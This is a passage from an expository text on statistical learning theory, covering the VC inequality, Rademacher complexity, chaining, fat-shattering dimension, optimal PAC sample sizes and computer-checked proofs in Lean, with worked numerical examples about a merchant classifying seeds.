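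### The chance of an uneven split

Suppose one of these rules is wrong on 4 of the 20 seeds. Its error rates on the two halves differ by 0.4 only if all four mistakes fall in the same half. This happens in 16,016 of the 184,756 ways to split the seeds into a first and a second half of 10, or 8.7 per cent.

For a general labelling, Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound the probability of a difference of at least ε/2 by 2 exp(−ε²m/8), but omit the calculation as "simple but long". Lin and Abu-Mostafa (2008) supply a calculation in *Proof of the VC Inequality*. If the rule makes K mistakes on the 2m points, its overall error rate is K/(2m). The two halves can differ by at least ε/2 only if the first half's rate is at least ε/4 away from this overall rate. Fixing the total at K makes the first half's rate more likely to be close to K/(2m) than it would be in m independent draws at that error rate, so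 large departures are no more likely in the deal. Hoeffding's inequality with a tolerance of ε/4 then gives 2 exp(−2m(ε/4)²), which is the required bound.

A different way of shuffling makes the calculation shorter. We pair the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′ and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. This also leaves every probability unchanged. The difference between the two error rates is now an average of m independent terms, each of which is either always 0 or equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each term lies in an interval of length 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives 2 exp(−m(ε/2)²/2), the same bound as before. Krapp and Wirth shuffle the samples this way in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (2024).

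The bound is loose for small samples. For the rule with 4 mistakes on 20 seeds, where m = 10 and ε/2 = 0.4, the bound is 0.90, while the true probability is 0.087.

### Why the exponential wins

Multiplying the factor 2 from the ghost sample, the τ_H(2m) labellings and the 2 exp(−ε²m/8) for each labelling gives the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, then τ_H(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d for m ≥ d. The logarithm of the whole bound is therefore at most

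ln 4 + d ln(2em/d) − ε²m/8

Doubling m adds only 0.69d to the middle term but doubles the last one, so the bound tends to 0. It does not depend on D, so every class of finite VC dimension has the uniform convergence property, given the measurability condition discussed below. For a class of infinite VC dimension, τ_H(2m) is 4^m. Increasing m by 1 multiplies this by 4 but reduces the exponential factor by at most 12 per cent, so the bound grows with m.

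The bound can take many readings to become useful. For rays and ε = 0.05, it rises to about 9,400 at 3,200 readings before it starts to fall. It is 309 at 20,000 readings and drops below 1 at about 40,600. At 50,000 readings it is 0.066, and at 60,000 it is 0.0035.

The proof takes the maximum over samples only in its last line. Until then, it uses the number of labellings of the actual 2m points, so the average of that number under D can replace τ_H(2m). Vapnik and Chervonenkis use the argument in this form for their fixed-distribution criterion.

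### Convergence with probability one

A polynomial times a decaying exponential has a finite sum over all m. As with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bounds for rays, it follows that with probability one the uniform deviation exceeds any fixed ε at only finitely many sample sizes. Applying this to ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shows that the uniform deviation tends to 0 with probability one.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis recover Glivenko's theorem by applying this result to rays, whose growth function is m + 1. The proof needs no grid and uses no property of the line except the number of labellings, and the same reasoning covers half-spaces in any number of dimensions. Chervonenkis recalls that he and Vapnik learned of the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem only after finding their proof, while preparing the final version of the 1968 announcement.

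The general argument covers more classes but gives weaker bounds for rays. With ε = 0.05, its bounds for rays, summed over all sample sizes from m upwards, total at most 0.05 once m reaches 78,253. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bounds meet the same limit once m reaches 1,798.

### Sample sizes for rays and half-planes

Setting the bound equal to δ gives an equation for the sample size m. For ε = δ = 0.05, the equation is m = 3,200 ln(80 τ_H(2m)). Since m appears on both sides, one solves it by repeated substitution.

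| Class | Labellings of 2m points | Sample size for ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rays, and the merchant's cut-off rules | 2m + 1 | 50,923 |
| Half-planes, exact count | (2m)² − 2m + 2 | 91,579 |
| Half-planes, growth lemma with d = 3 | about (2m)³/6 | 127,824 |
| Convex sets in the plane | 4^m | none |

At these sample sizes, the growth lemma overstates the number of half-plane labellings by a factor of about 40,000, but this increases the required sample size by only about 40 per cent. For ERM to come within 0.05 of the best cut-off, the seeds must be 0.025-representative, and the inequality then requires about 222,600 seeds.

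These numbers are far larger than the tasks require. The sharp inequality for rays requires 738 readings instead of 50,923, and applying it twice gives 3,506 seeds for cut-off rules with arbitrary labels. Even the crude count of 32-bit cut-offs gave 5,174 seeds.

### Where the proof loses a factor of 69

For rays, the sharp inequality gives a sample size of ln(40)/(2ε²), and the 1971 inequality gives ln(80(2m + 1))/(ε²/8). The ratio of 69 is the product of 16 from the exponent and 4.3 from the logarithm.

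The factor of 16 arises because the proof halves the tolerance twice. Replacing the true error with the ghost error leaves a difference of ε/2 between the two halves of the combined sample. The first half then deviates from the overall rate by ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality squares the tolerance, so a quarter of the tolerance requires a sample 16 times as large.

The factor 2 from the ghost sample adds 0.7 to the logarithm, or about 2,200 readings. Counting 101,847 labellings adds 11.5, or about 36,900 readings. Much of the second amount is overcounting, because most of these labellings belong to rays that are almost identical.

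The factor of 16 is avoidable. Catoni's *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* does without symmetrisation and allows a second sample, called a shadow sample, of any size. A longer second sample also improves the 1971 argument. If the ghost sample is a thousand times as long as the real one, its error lies so close to the true error that the proof can set aside ε/100 for the first step instead of ε/2. The real sample is now a small part of the 1,001m points, so its error rate must differ from the overall rate by 0.989ε instead of ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, so the exponent becomes almost 2ε²m. The number of labellings rises to 1,001m + 1, but it affects the required sample size only through its logarithm. For rays, the result is 4,005 readings.

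The union bound over labellings accounts for almost all of the difference between 4,005 and 738. Arguments that use the similarity between neighbouring hypotheses can remove the logarithm of m. Other work improves the constants. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) treats a version in which hypotheses with small errors have narrower margins. It reduces a constant in an earlier bound from 4 to 3/2 by using Jensen's inequality in the symmetrisation step.

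Other proofs give much looser bounds on the sample size. Krapp and Wirth, who focus on measurability rather than sample sizes, bound the average of the uniform deviation and then apply Markov's inequality. Their sample size therefore grows like 1/δ², compared with ln(1/δ) in the 1971 bound, and is about 16 million for rays.

### Union bounds that fail

Applied directly to an infinite class, the union bound adds infinitely many copies of 2 exp(−2mε²), even if the merchant uses only rational cut-offs. Ngo (2011), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theorem and the Double Sampling Trick*, calls the bound "useless" here and describes the double sample as a way of projecting down to a finite case.

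Projecting onto the real sample alone, without a ghost sample, does not give a valid proof. The argument chooses one hypothesis for each labelling of the m sampled points and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each choice, which would give the bound 2τ_H(m) exp(−2mε²). But the chosen hypotheses depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. Hypotheses that label the sample identically can also have different true errors, so the supremum of the deviation over the chosen hypotheses need not equal the supremum over the class. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman, 2026) states the theorem with this bound and bases its refinement on the same step, assuming that the two suprema are equal.

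The bound of Iosevich and colleagues is false in general. Let the class consist of all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 with at most ten points, and draw ten points uniformly. The uniform deviation is always 1, as it is for the class of all finite subsets. For ε = 0.99, their bound is 2 × 1,024 × exp(−19.6), or about 0.000006, but the true probability is 1. The 1971 inequality gives more than 700,000, which is correct but useless. The refinement adds a term of 0.4748 τ_H(m)/√m, which for rays exceeds 1 by itself at every m ≥ 2.

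### Suprema that have no probability

Only measurable events have probabilities. A countable union of measurable events is measurable, but an uncountable union need not be. The event that S is bad for some hypothesis in H is a union of one event per hypothesis, so it may have no probability when H is uncountable.

The proof uses two suprema, the uniform deviation and the largest difference between the errors on S and S′, and needs the corresponding event for each to be measurable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that both suprema are measurable. Krapp and Wirth make the assumption explicit and call a class well-behaved if each hypothesis is measurable and both suprema are measurable for all large enough samples.

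Pestov (2011) explains in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* that the proof depends on Fubini's theorem, which permits averaging over the two samples in either order. He illustrates how this step can fail with the earlier example of nested countable sets, which Durst and Dudley built by assuming the continuum hypothesis and reordering the numbers from 0 to 1.

The contradiction already appears with ten draws and ten ghost draws from the uniform distribution. Whatever the first ten are, only countably many numbers precede the last of them in the new order, so with probability one all ten ghost draws come later. Some set in the class then contains all of S and none of S′. If shuffling the twenty draws changed no probabilities, this event would have probability 1 in 184,756, the chance that a random deal puts the ten earliest points into the first half. The two probabilities conflict because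 the event is not measurable, so the symmetry step does not apply to it.

The usual remedy is to show that the suprema can be taken over a countable subset of the class. A class H is universally separable if it has a countable subset H_0 such that every h in H is a limit of hypotheses h_1, h_2, … from H_0, in the sense that at each point x the predictions h_n(x) eventually equal h(x). The suprema over H then equal those over H_0, which are measurable because a supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable. For the merchant's class, the rational cut-offs suffice, because rational cut-offs that increase to t eventually agree with the cut-off t at any given reading.

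Many standard classes meet this condition, and most others that occur in practice meet a more technical one called permissibility. Krapp and Wirth prove learnability for a family of classes that includes neural networks with the usual activation functions for two-label problems. They also observe that the difficulty disappears if the distribution is concentrated on finitely many points, as with any data that a computer stores in a fixed format.

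In the realisable case, the proof requires the events it uses to be Borel, the standard notion of measurability, only up to a set of probability zero. Gupta considers the class consisting of the empty set and the single points of a set A that is analytic, meaning a measurable image of a well-behaved space, but not Borel. For this class, the event that the ghost error exceeds the sample error by a given amount is not Borel, but it differs from a Borel event only by a set of probability zero.

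Classes that meet no such condition can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails. Pestov proves that, under Martin's Axiom, a weaker assumption than the continuum hypothesis, every class of finite VC dimension is PAC learnable in the realisable case if each of its sets has a probability under every distribution. His learner goes through the class in a fixed order and returns the first hypothesis that fits the sample. For the nested sets together with the whole interval, the whole interval comes first. If the data are uniform and the target is the whole interval, every label is 1 and the learner returns the whole interval. If the target is instead a countable set, the labels are all 0 with probability one, and the learner returns some countable set, whose true error is 0.

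## Real-valued losses and the smallest sufficient sample

Proofs that count labellings add an avoidable logarithmic factor to the sample size, and they fail when the loss can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the merchant predicts the probability that a seed will sprout, and the loss is the absolute difference between this probability and the outcome. Rules that predict 0.700 and 0.701 for a seed have different losses on it, so an infinite class can have infinitely many loss patterns on a single seed. We can avoid both problems by measuring how closely the losses can follow random noise instead of counting patterns.

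### Random signs

Let F be a class of functions on examples, here the functions z ↦ ℓ(h, z), one for each hypothesis h. Fix a sample z_1, …, z_m and toss a fair coin for each example to obtain a sign σ_i of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of F on the sample is

R_S(F) = the average over the signs of sup over f in F of (σ_1 f(z_1) + … + σ_m f(z_m)) / m

and R_m(F) is the average of R_S(F) over samples from D. A single function has complexity 0, because its signed sum averages to zero. A class that produces every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, because some function matches all the signs.

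For the merchant's cut-off rules with yes-or-no labels, the complexity can be calculated exactly. Apart from a term that averages to zero, the signed sum for a cut-off adds one random sign for each seed with a reading above the cut-off. As the cut-off moves down, this sum follows a random walk with one step per seed, and the supremum is the highest point of the walk. The highest point averages 2.08 for ten seeds, so the complexity is 0.208. For 10,000 seeds it averages 79.3, and the complexity is 0.0079.

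The expected value of the largest excess of true error over sample error is at most 2R_m(F). The proof first replaces the true error with the error on a ghost sample, which cannot lower the expected supremum because the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. It then randomly swaps the i-th examples of the two samples, as before, which puts a random sign σ_i in front of the difference f(z′_i) − f(z_i). Finally, it splits the supremum of the difference into two suprema, one for each sample, each with expected value R_m(F). The same argument covers sample errors that are too high. For cut-off rules and 10,000 seeds, the bound is 0.016, compared with 0.043 from counting labellings.

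McDiarmid's inequality turns this bound on an average into one that holds with high probability. If changing any one of m independent inputs changes a quantity by at most c, the quantity exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)). Changing one example moves every sample error by at most 1/m when losses lie between 0 and 1, so it also moves the largest excess by at most 1/m. With c = 1/m, the probability is at most exp(−2mt²), as in Hoeffding's inequality for one hypothesis. Applying this to both directions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

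|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ 2R_m(F) + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For the cut-off rules and ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,450 seeds are enough, compared with 3,506 from applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality twice and 50,923 from the 1971 inequality. R_m(F) depends on the unknown distribution, but R_S(F), the value for the actual sample, also changes by at most 1/m when one example changes. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality therefore lets the learner replace R_m(F) with R_S(F) if the margin is made slightly wider.

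### Linear predictors of bounded norm

Suppose the inputs are vectors of length at most 1 in n dimensions, and the class consists of the predictors x ↦ w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B. For given signs, the signed sum is the product of w with the vector σ_1 x_1 + … + σ_m x_m. It is largest when w points in the direction of that vector, so the supremum is B/m times the vector's length. The squared length has an expected value of |x_1|² + … + |x_m|², because the signs are independent and the cross terms average to zero. This is at most m, so the expected length is at most √m, and

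R_S ≤ B/√m

The bound does not depend on the dimension n. For example, let B = 1, let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be |w·x − y|. This loss changes no faster than the prediction, so by a standard contraction lemma its complexity is no larger than that of the predictions. The loss ranges from 0 to 2, which doubles McDiarmid's term compared with a loss between 0 and 1. About 8,900 examples then give ε = δ = 0.05 for any n.

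Half-spaces in ten million dimensions have a VC dimension of about ten million, so no such guarantee exists for the rule "predict 1 if w·x ≥ 0". The two results are consistent because shrinking w does not change the sign of w·x, so limiting the length of w does not rule out any half-space. The limit constrains the size of w·x, and the guarantee covers only losses that change gradually with w·x. Norm bounds for neural networks build on the same idea.

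A different norm brings the dimension back, but only through its logarithm. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and that every coordinate of x lies between −1 and 1. The signed sum is then largest at a weight vector with a single entry of +1 or −1, so only 2n predictors matter. Massart's lemma covers finite sets. If N functions each have a root-mean-square value of at most r on the sample, then

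R_S ≤ r √(2 ln N / m)

With r = 1 and N = 2n, the complexity is at most √(2 ln(2n)/m), which is 5.4/√m for a million coordinates.

### Covers and chaining

To apply Massart's lemma to an infinite class, we choose finitely many representatives. We represent each function by the vector of its m values on the sample, and measure the distance between two vectors by the root mean square of the differences between their entries. A cover at radius r is a finite set of vectors such that every function in the class lies within r of at least one of them. The covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest such cover.

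A cover uses one representative for many similar labellings, whereas the union bound counts every labelling separately. On 1,000 different readings the cut-off rules produce 1,001 labellings. Five of these are enough if each rule may disagree with its representative on up to a tenth of the readings, and 48 are enough for a hundredth. For any class of VC dimension d, David Haussler proved in 1995 that at most (C/p)^d representatives suffice for disagreement on a fraction p of the sample, where C is a constant. This bound does not depend on the sample size m. Disagreement on a fraction p corresponds to a distance of √p, so ln N(r) is at most d ln(C/r²).

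Replacing every function by its representative changes the signed average by at most r. For functions with values between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma then gives

R_S ≤ r + √(2 ln N(r) / m)

Increasing r increases the first term and decreases the second. The best r is about √(d/m), which still leaves a bound of order √(d ln(m/d)/m).

Chaining removes the logarithm by using covers at many radii, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each function has a representative at each level, so it can be written as a sum of steps from one representative to the next, plus a small remainder. The step to level i has length at most 3·2^(−i), and there are at most N(2^(−i))² different steps. Massart's lemma applies to each level separately. The logarithm of the number of steps grows roughly like d·i, while the length of a step halves from one level to the next. The total is therefore a constant times √(d/m) times the sum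 of √i/2^i, which stays below 1.35 however many levels there are. Chaining multiplies the term for the finest cover by the length of the shortest steps, whereas a single-cover argument multiplies it by the full length of the functions.

Adding McDiarmid's term gives a sample size of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

while the growth lemma and a ghost sample give (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Alon, Hanneke and colleagues credit the sharper result to a combination of Dudley's chaining method (1978), Haussler's covers and Talagrand's bounds for empirical processes (1994).

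No proof can improve on this order for a general class of VC dimension d. Suppose the data are uniform on d points that the class shatters, and every label is 0. Then for each subset of the d points, some hypothesis errs on exactly that subset. The gap between sample error and true error is largest for the hypothesis that errs on exactly the points that appear more than m/d times in the sample. The relative frequency of a single point typically differs from 1/d by about √(1/(dm)), and summing the excesses gives an average uniform deviation of about 0.4√(d/m) when m is much larger than d. Reducing this to 0.05 takes about 64d examples. For half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions that is about 64,000, whereas the earlier argument, which only counted unsampled points, gave a minimum of 951.

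### The fat-shattering dimension

For real-valued functions, the counterpart of the VC dimension depends on a scale γ > 0. The fat-shattering dimension fat_γ(F) is the largest d for which there are points x_1, …, x_d and fixed levels r_1, …, r_d such that, for every way of marking the points high or low, some function in F is at least r_i + γ/2 at each high point and at most r_i − γ/2 at each low point. If the functions take only the values 0 and 1 and γ is at most 1, this is the VC dimension. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced fat-shattering into learning theory in 1994. Some papers use γ in place of γ/2, which doubles the required gap between high and low values.

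One example is the class of functions on the interval [0, 1] with values between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most 1. To shatter two points at scale γ, the class must contain a function that is high at the first and low at the second, and another that does the reverse. The slope limit makes this possible only if the points are at least γ apart. Points spaced γ apart can be shattered with all levels at 0, so fat_γ = ⌊1/γ⌋ + 1. This is 11 at scale 0.1 and 101 at scale 0.01, so the dimension is finite at every scale but grows without bound as the scale shrinks. On the whole real line there is room for any number of points, so the dimension is infinite at every scale up to 2.

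Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a bounded class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale (*Scale-sensitive dimensions, uniform convergence, and learnability*, 1997). This theorem explains why the functions of slope at most 1 form a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class on the interval but not on the line.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the dimension is infinite at scale γ. As in the argument for infinite VC dimension, draw the sample uniformly from a shattered set much larger than the sample size m. One function in the class is high on the sampled points and low on the others, and another does the opposite. If the levels were all equal, each function would have a gap of almost γ between sample average and true average. Unequal levels can reduce one gap but raise the other by the same amount, so at least one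 gap is still almost γ.

For the converse, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues generalised the growth lemma. If fat_γ is finite, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within 2γ at every sample point grows no faster than (ln m)². Since (ln m)² grows more slowly than m, Dudley, Giné and Zinn's criterion for uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes applies.

### Error γ + ε with the binary sample size

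Knowing the dimension at one scale γ does not guarantee an error below γ. The class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ has fat_γ equal to 0, because no two of its functions differ by γ at any point. But under a distribution in which no single point has positive probability, some function in the class is almost 0 on the whole sample and almost γ everywhere else, so the uniform deviation is γ at every sample size. The best possible guarantee from fat_γ alone is an error of γ + ε, where more data reduce only ε.

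The 1997 proof guaranteed an error of a constant times γ, where the constant was at least 10. In 1998, Peter Bartlett and Philip Long reduced the constant to anything above 2. Both results required extra logarithms in the sample size. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023; journal version 2025) removed the logarithms by chaining but did not reach the best error. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) reached the best error but kept logarithms. In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues reached the best error without the extra logarithms.

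| Result | Error from the dimension d at scale γ | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Alon, Ben-David and colleagues | Cγ + ε, C at least 10 | binary size times logarithms |
| Bartlett and Long | Cγ + ε, any C above 2 | binary size times logarithms |
| Colomboni and colleagues | Cγ + ε, C unspecified | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Aiyer and colleagues | γ + ε | binary size times logarithms |
| Alon, Hanneke and colleagues | γ + ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

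The factor of 2 in Bartlett and Long's result comes from an indirect way of finding a cover. Earlier proofs chose as many functions as possible that were all more than γ apart, and used them as a cover at radius γ. Symmetrisation then doubled this radius, giving an error of 2γ. Guaranteeing an error of γ requires covers at radii just above γ/2.

Aiyer and colleagues build such covers directly. Suppose a representative g is within γ/2 + s of a function f at every sample point. They mark a point "up" if f exceeds g by at least γ/2, "down" if f is below g by at least γ/2, and leave it unmarked otherwise. These partial labellings have VC dimension at most d, so a moderate number of complete labellings is enough to include, for each partial one, a labelling that agrees with it at every marked point. Moving g up or down by s/2 according to the matching labelling gives a new representative within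 γ/2 + s/2 of f, so each round halves the excess over γ/2.

Their main theorem states that a bounded class converges uniformly to within γ exactly when its dimension is finite at every scale above γ, and that both conditions are equivalent to learnability to within γ/2. The class of all functions with values between 0 and γ shows how learning can be more accurate than estimation. A learner that always predicts γ/2 is within γ/2 of every function in the class, so its expected absolute error is at most γ/2 above that of the best function, although the sample averages of some functions are wrong by almost γ.

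Aiyer and colleagues apply the theorem to tests of generative models. These tests often measure a model's distance from the true distribution as the largest difference in expected value over a class of bounded test functions. If the dimension of the class is finite at every scale, data from the true distribution suffice to estimate this distance. If not, the best general guarantee when choosing between two models is that the chosen one is at most three times as far from the true distribution as the other, plus a small error. Their proof would fail if the uniform bound were weaker by a factor of 2.

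Classical chaining cannot reach the error γ + ε with these covers. Their radii shrink towards γ/2, not 0, so the steps between successive representatives can stay almost γ long, however many levels there are. In a standard form of the bound, this leads to an error of 4γ after symmetrisation. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues shorten the steps by aligning the covers. Let y be the representative of f at radius R, and let x be a member of the next cover within a smaller radius r of f. Then f lies in the overlap of the balls around y and x. This overlap fits inside a ball of radius r whose centre is at most √(R² − r²) from y, so that centre can replace x. If γ/2 is 0.05 and the two radii are 0.0539 and 0.0510, alignment reduces the bound on the step from 0.105 to 0.018. ChatGPT supplied this geometric lemma, and the authors checked it.

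Alignment requires more representatives, because the new centre depends on the earlier ones. The steps shrink geometrically, so this changes only the constant. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues also needed covers whose size does not depend on m, which they got by letting each representative be inaccurate on a small fraction of the sample. At radius γ/2 + ε, the logarithm of their cover's size is at most a constant times d ln³(e/ε). They ask whether the ln³ factor could be reduced to a single logarithm, as Mendelson and Vershynin showed for a radius of a constant times γ. A smaller cover would not improve the order of the sample size, which is already optimal in d, ε and δ. Aiyer and colleagues leave open how fast the logarithm of the covering number can grow at radii between one and two times the smallest scale above which the dimension is finite.

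These theorems establish orders of growth and give no practical sample sizes. In the proof by Colomboni and colleagues, who did not try to optimise the constants, the confidence term alone requires 4.6 million examples for ε = δ = 0.05 and values between 0 and 1. A theorem that uses the fat-shattering dimension at only one scale can also be far from the best for a particular class. For the functions of slope at most 1 on the interval, integration by parts shows that the gap between sample average and expected value is at most the area between the sample and true distribution functions, which is at most their largest vertical distance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then shows that 738 readings suffice for the same ε and δ. To guarantee the same total error of 0.05 from the fat-shattering dimension, one could take γ = ε = 0.025, where d is 41. The expression (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is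 then about 70,000, before multiplying by any constant.

### Fewer examples without noise

When some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, ERM needs on the order of 1/ε examples rather than 1/ε², as with finite classes. This is because ERM then only has to eliminate the bad hypotheses and does not need accurate estimates of their errors. A hypothesis with true error 0.01 is eliminated by its first mistake, which takes about 100 examples on average. Uniform convergence requires accurate estimates of every error, including those near 1/2, where the sample error has the most variance. For a hypothesis with true error 1/2, the sample error has a standard deviation of 1/(2√m), so estimating the true error to within 0.01 takes at least about 2,500 examples.

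If the merchant's labels follow a cut-off exactly, ERM returns a cut-off with true error above ε only if no reading falls in a stretch of probability ε on one side of the true cut-off. This happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m. For ε = δ = 0.05, 72 seeds are enough for ERM to succeed, whereas the sample size that makes the sample errors of all cut-offs accurate to within 0.05 is 877.

For a general class of VC dimension d, a ghost sample again helps. Suppose a hypothesis makes no mistakes on the real sample and k mistakes on the ghost sample. After random swaps within the pairs, all k mistakes are still in the ghost sample with probability at most 2^(−k). A hypothesis with true error above ε usually makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the ghost sample, so the exponent is proportional to εm instead of ε²m. The union bound over labellings then gives a sample size of the order of

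(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here chaining cannot remove the logarithm, because some ERM rules need the extra samples. Suppose the instrument shows 99 equally likely readings and every label is 0. The class contains the rule "always predict 0" and, for each reading, the rule that predicts 1 for that reading only, so its VC dimension is 1. Consider an ERM rule that returns the hypothesis for some unseen reading whenever there is one. That hypothesis makes no mistakes on the sample, but its true error is 1/99, just above 0.01. The ERM rule therefore does not reach ε = 0.01 until all 99 readings have appeared, which takes 513 draws on average. With k readings the average is about k ln k, which is where the factor ln(1/ε) comes from. Another ERM rule, which returns "always predict 0" whenever it fits the sample, needs no data for this distribution.

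A bound that covers every ERM rule must cover the worst one, so it cannot be better than this. Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015; journal version 2016) gives a learner that needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, and no learner can improve on that order. This learner builds on a method of Hans Simon. It trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and returns their majority vote, which need not belong to H. The vote is wrong about an input only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong about it, and classifiers trained on different data tend to make different mistakes.

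Simpler votes also work. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that the same order is achieved by bagging, a standard technique from 1996 that trains each classifier on a random resample of the data. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that a vote of just three ERM classifiers has expected error of the best possible order, which no single ERM classifier can guarantee. They conjectured that the same is true with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture for classifiers trained on three separate blocks of the sample.

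With noise, a single ERM classifier is as good as any learner, up to a constant factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) attributes this to the chaining bounds. Uniform convergence therefore gives the right order of sample size for learning with arbitrary labels, where the best hypothesis may have a large error, but it overestimates the sample size when the best error is zero.

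Chaining and localisation can improve the rate for other noisy problems. Localisation applies the uniform bound only to functions close to the best one, where the losses vary less. In linear regression with squared error, Gaussian noise of variance σ² and m fixed inputs, localisation bounds the average squared prediction error at those inputs by a constant times σ²r/m, where r is the number of linearly independent directions in the inputs. The error therefore falls like 1/m despite the noisy labels.

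### Computer-checked proofs

Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used it to prove a series of results that build on the definition of Rademacher complexity, including the factor of 2 from random signs, McDiarmid's inequality, the bounds for linear predictors under both norms, and a chaining bound. Their definition takes the absolute value of the signed sum, so they also proved lemmas that connect it with the one-sided version used in chaining.

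Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, to keep the suprema measurable. They then extend it to classes whose functions depend continuously on parameters in a separable space, which is a space where some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Yes-or-no cut-off rules don't meet the continuity condition, because a prediction jumps when the cut-off passes the reading, so they still need the reduction to rational cut-offs.

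In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. The code covers chaining for a general kind of random process, localisation, and the regression result above. The humans planned the proofs and divided them into small lemmas, and the agent wrote most of the formal steps. The agent proved about 15 per cent of the results alone, about 30 per cent from a sketch, and 40 per cent from a full proof in ordinary mathematical language. The last 15 per cent needed direct human intervention.

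Formalizing the proofs exposed assumptions that textbooks usually omit. The regression theorem, for instance, requires certain suprema to have finite expected values at two different radii, and the class to contain functions at an exact distance from the true one. The chaining theorem for Gaussian noise requires the largest positive and largest negative fluctuations each to have a finite expected value. Not all of these omissions are gaps in the mathematics. Lean assigns 0 to an integral that does not exist, so a formal statement must rule this case out, and Zhang and colleagues note that most ordinary classes satisfy the distance condition automatically.

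A checked proof establishes only the statement that someone typed in. Zhang and colleagues found three false statements in their own library that had survived several rounds of review by the agent. One required a bound on the ratio of the covering numbers at radii ε and 2ε, which does not follow from the covering numbers being finite. Another used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that was not monotone. The agent could not prove these statements and kept proposing larger rewrites until the humans constructed counterexamples. They recommend that people check every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

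## Learning and estimating when the property fails

By the three-line lemma, a class with the uniform convergence property is learnable whenever the loss is bounded. The converse holds for yes-or-no labels, by the fundamental theorem, and for real-valued predictions under squared error, but not for every kind of loss or label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study a general form of learning problem due to Vapnik, in which the loss ℓ(h, z) can be any bounded function of a hypothesis h and an example z. In clustering, for instance, h is a set of k centres, z is a point, and the loss is the squared distance from z to the nearest centre. Some problems of this form are learnable even though uniform convergence fails, and ERM fails on some of these.

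### One hypothesis that beats all the others

Suppose the merchant may use any rule on the interval from 0 to 1. Each seed costs 0.1 to classify, plus 0.9 if the rule is wrong. The class also includes a laboratory test that is always right and costs 0.05 per seed. ERM chooses the test on every sample, because its loss on every seed is lower than any rule's. ERM learns perfectly, yet a rule that memorises the sample still has a sample error of 0.1 and a true error of 0.55, however many seeds the merchant draws.

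Vapnik regarded such cases as trivial and introduced strict consistency to exclude them. ERM is strictly consistent if, for every number c, the lowest sample error among the hypotheses with true error at least c converges in probability to the lowest true error among them. The merchant's problem does not meet this condition at c = 0.5. On every sample, some rule is right on all the sampled seeds and wrong on all others, so its sample error is 0.1 and its true error is 1. Vapnik proved that, for each distribution, strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, which means that the largest amount by which any hypothesis's true error exceeds its sample error tends to 0.

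When the loss is 0 or 1, a dominating hypothesis cannot make ERM reliable in a class of infinite VC dimension. No rule can have a loss below 0, so ERM may still return a rule that fits the sample and errs elsewhere. Vapnik's theorem seemed to imply that, apart from trivial cases, ERM works only where uniform convergence holds.

### Masked coordinates

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a counterexample without a dominating hypothesis. A hypothesis is a vector h of length at most 1. An example consists of another such vector x and a mask that hides some coordinates. The loss is the length of h − x, counting only the visible coordinates. This loss is convex in h, meaning that its value at the midpoint of two hypotheses is at most the average of its values at the two. Its values at two hypotheses also differ by at most the distance between those hypotheses.

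Suppose x is 0 in every example and the mask hides each coordinate independently with probability 1/2. The hypothesis h = 0 has zero error. The hypothesis e_j, which has a 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, has loss 1 whenever coordinate j is visible, so its true error is 1/2. But if all the sampled masks hide coordinate j, its sample error is 0. As with Abu-Mostafa's 10,000 coins, at least one of 10,000 coordinates will almost certainly stay hidden throughout ten examples. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate stays hidden with probability one at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails.

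In this version ERM may still return 0, since 0 also has a sample error of 0. To force ERM to fail, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss:

0.01 × the sum over i of 2^(−i) (h_i − 1)²

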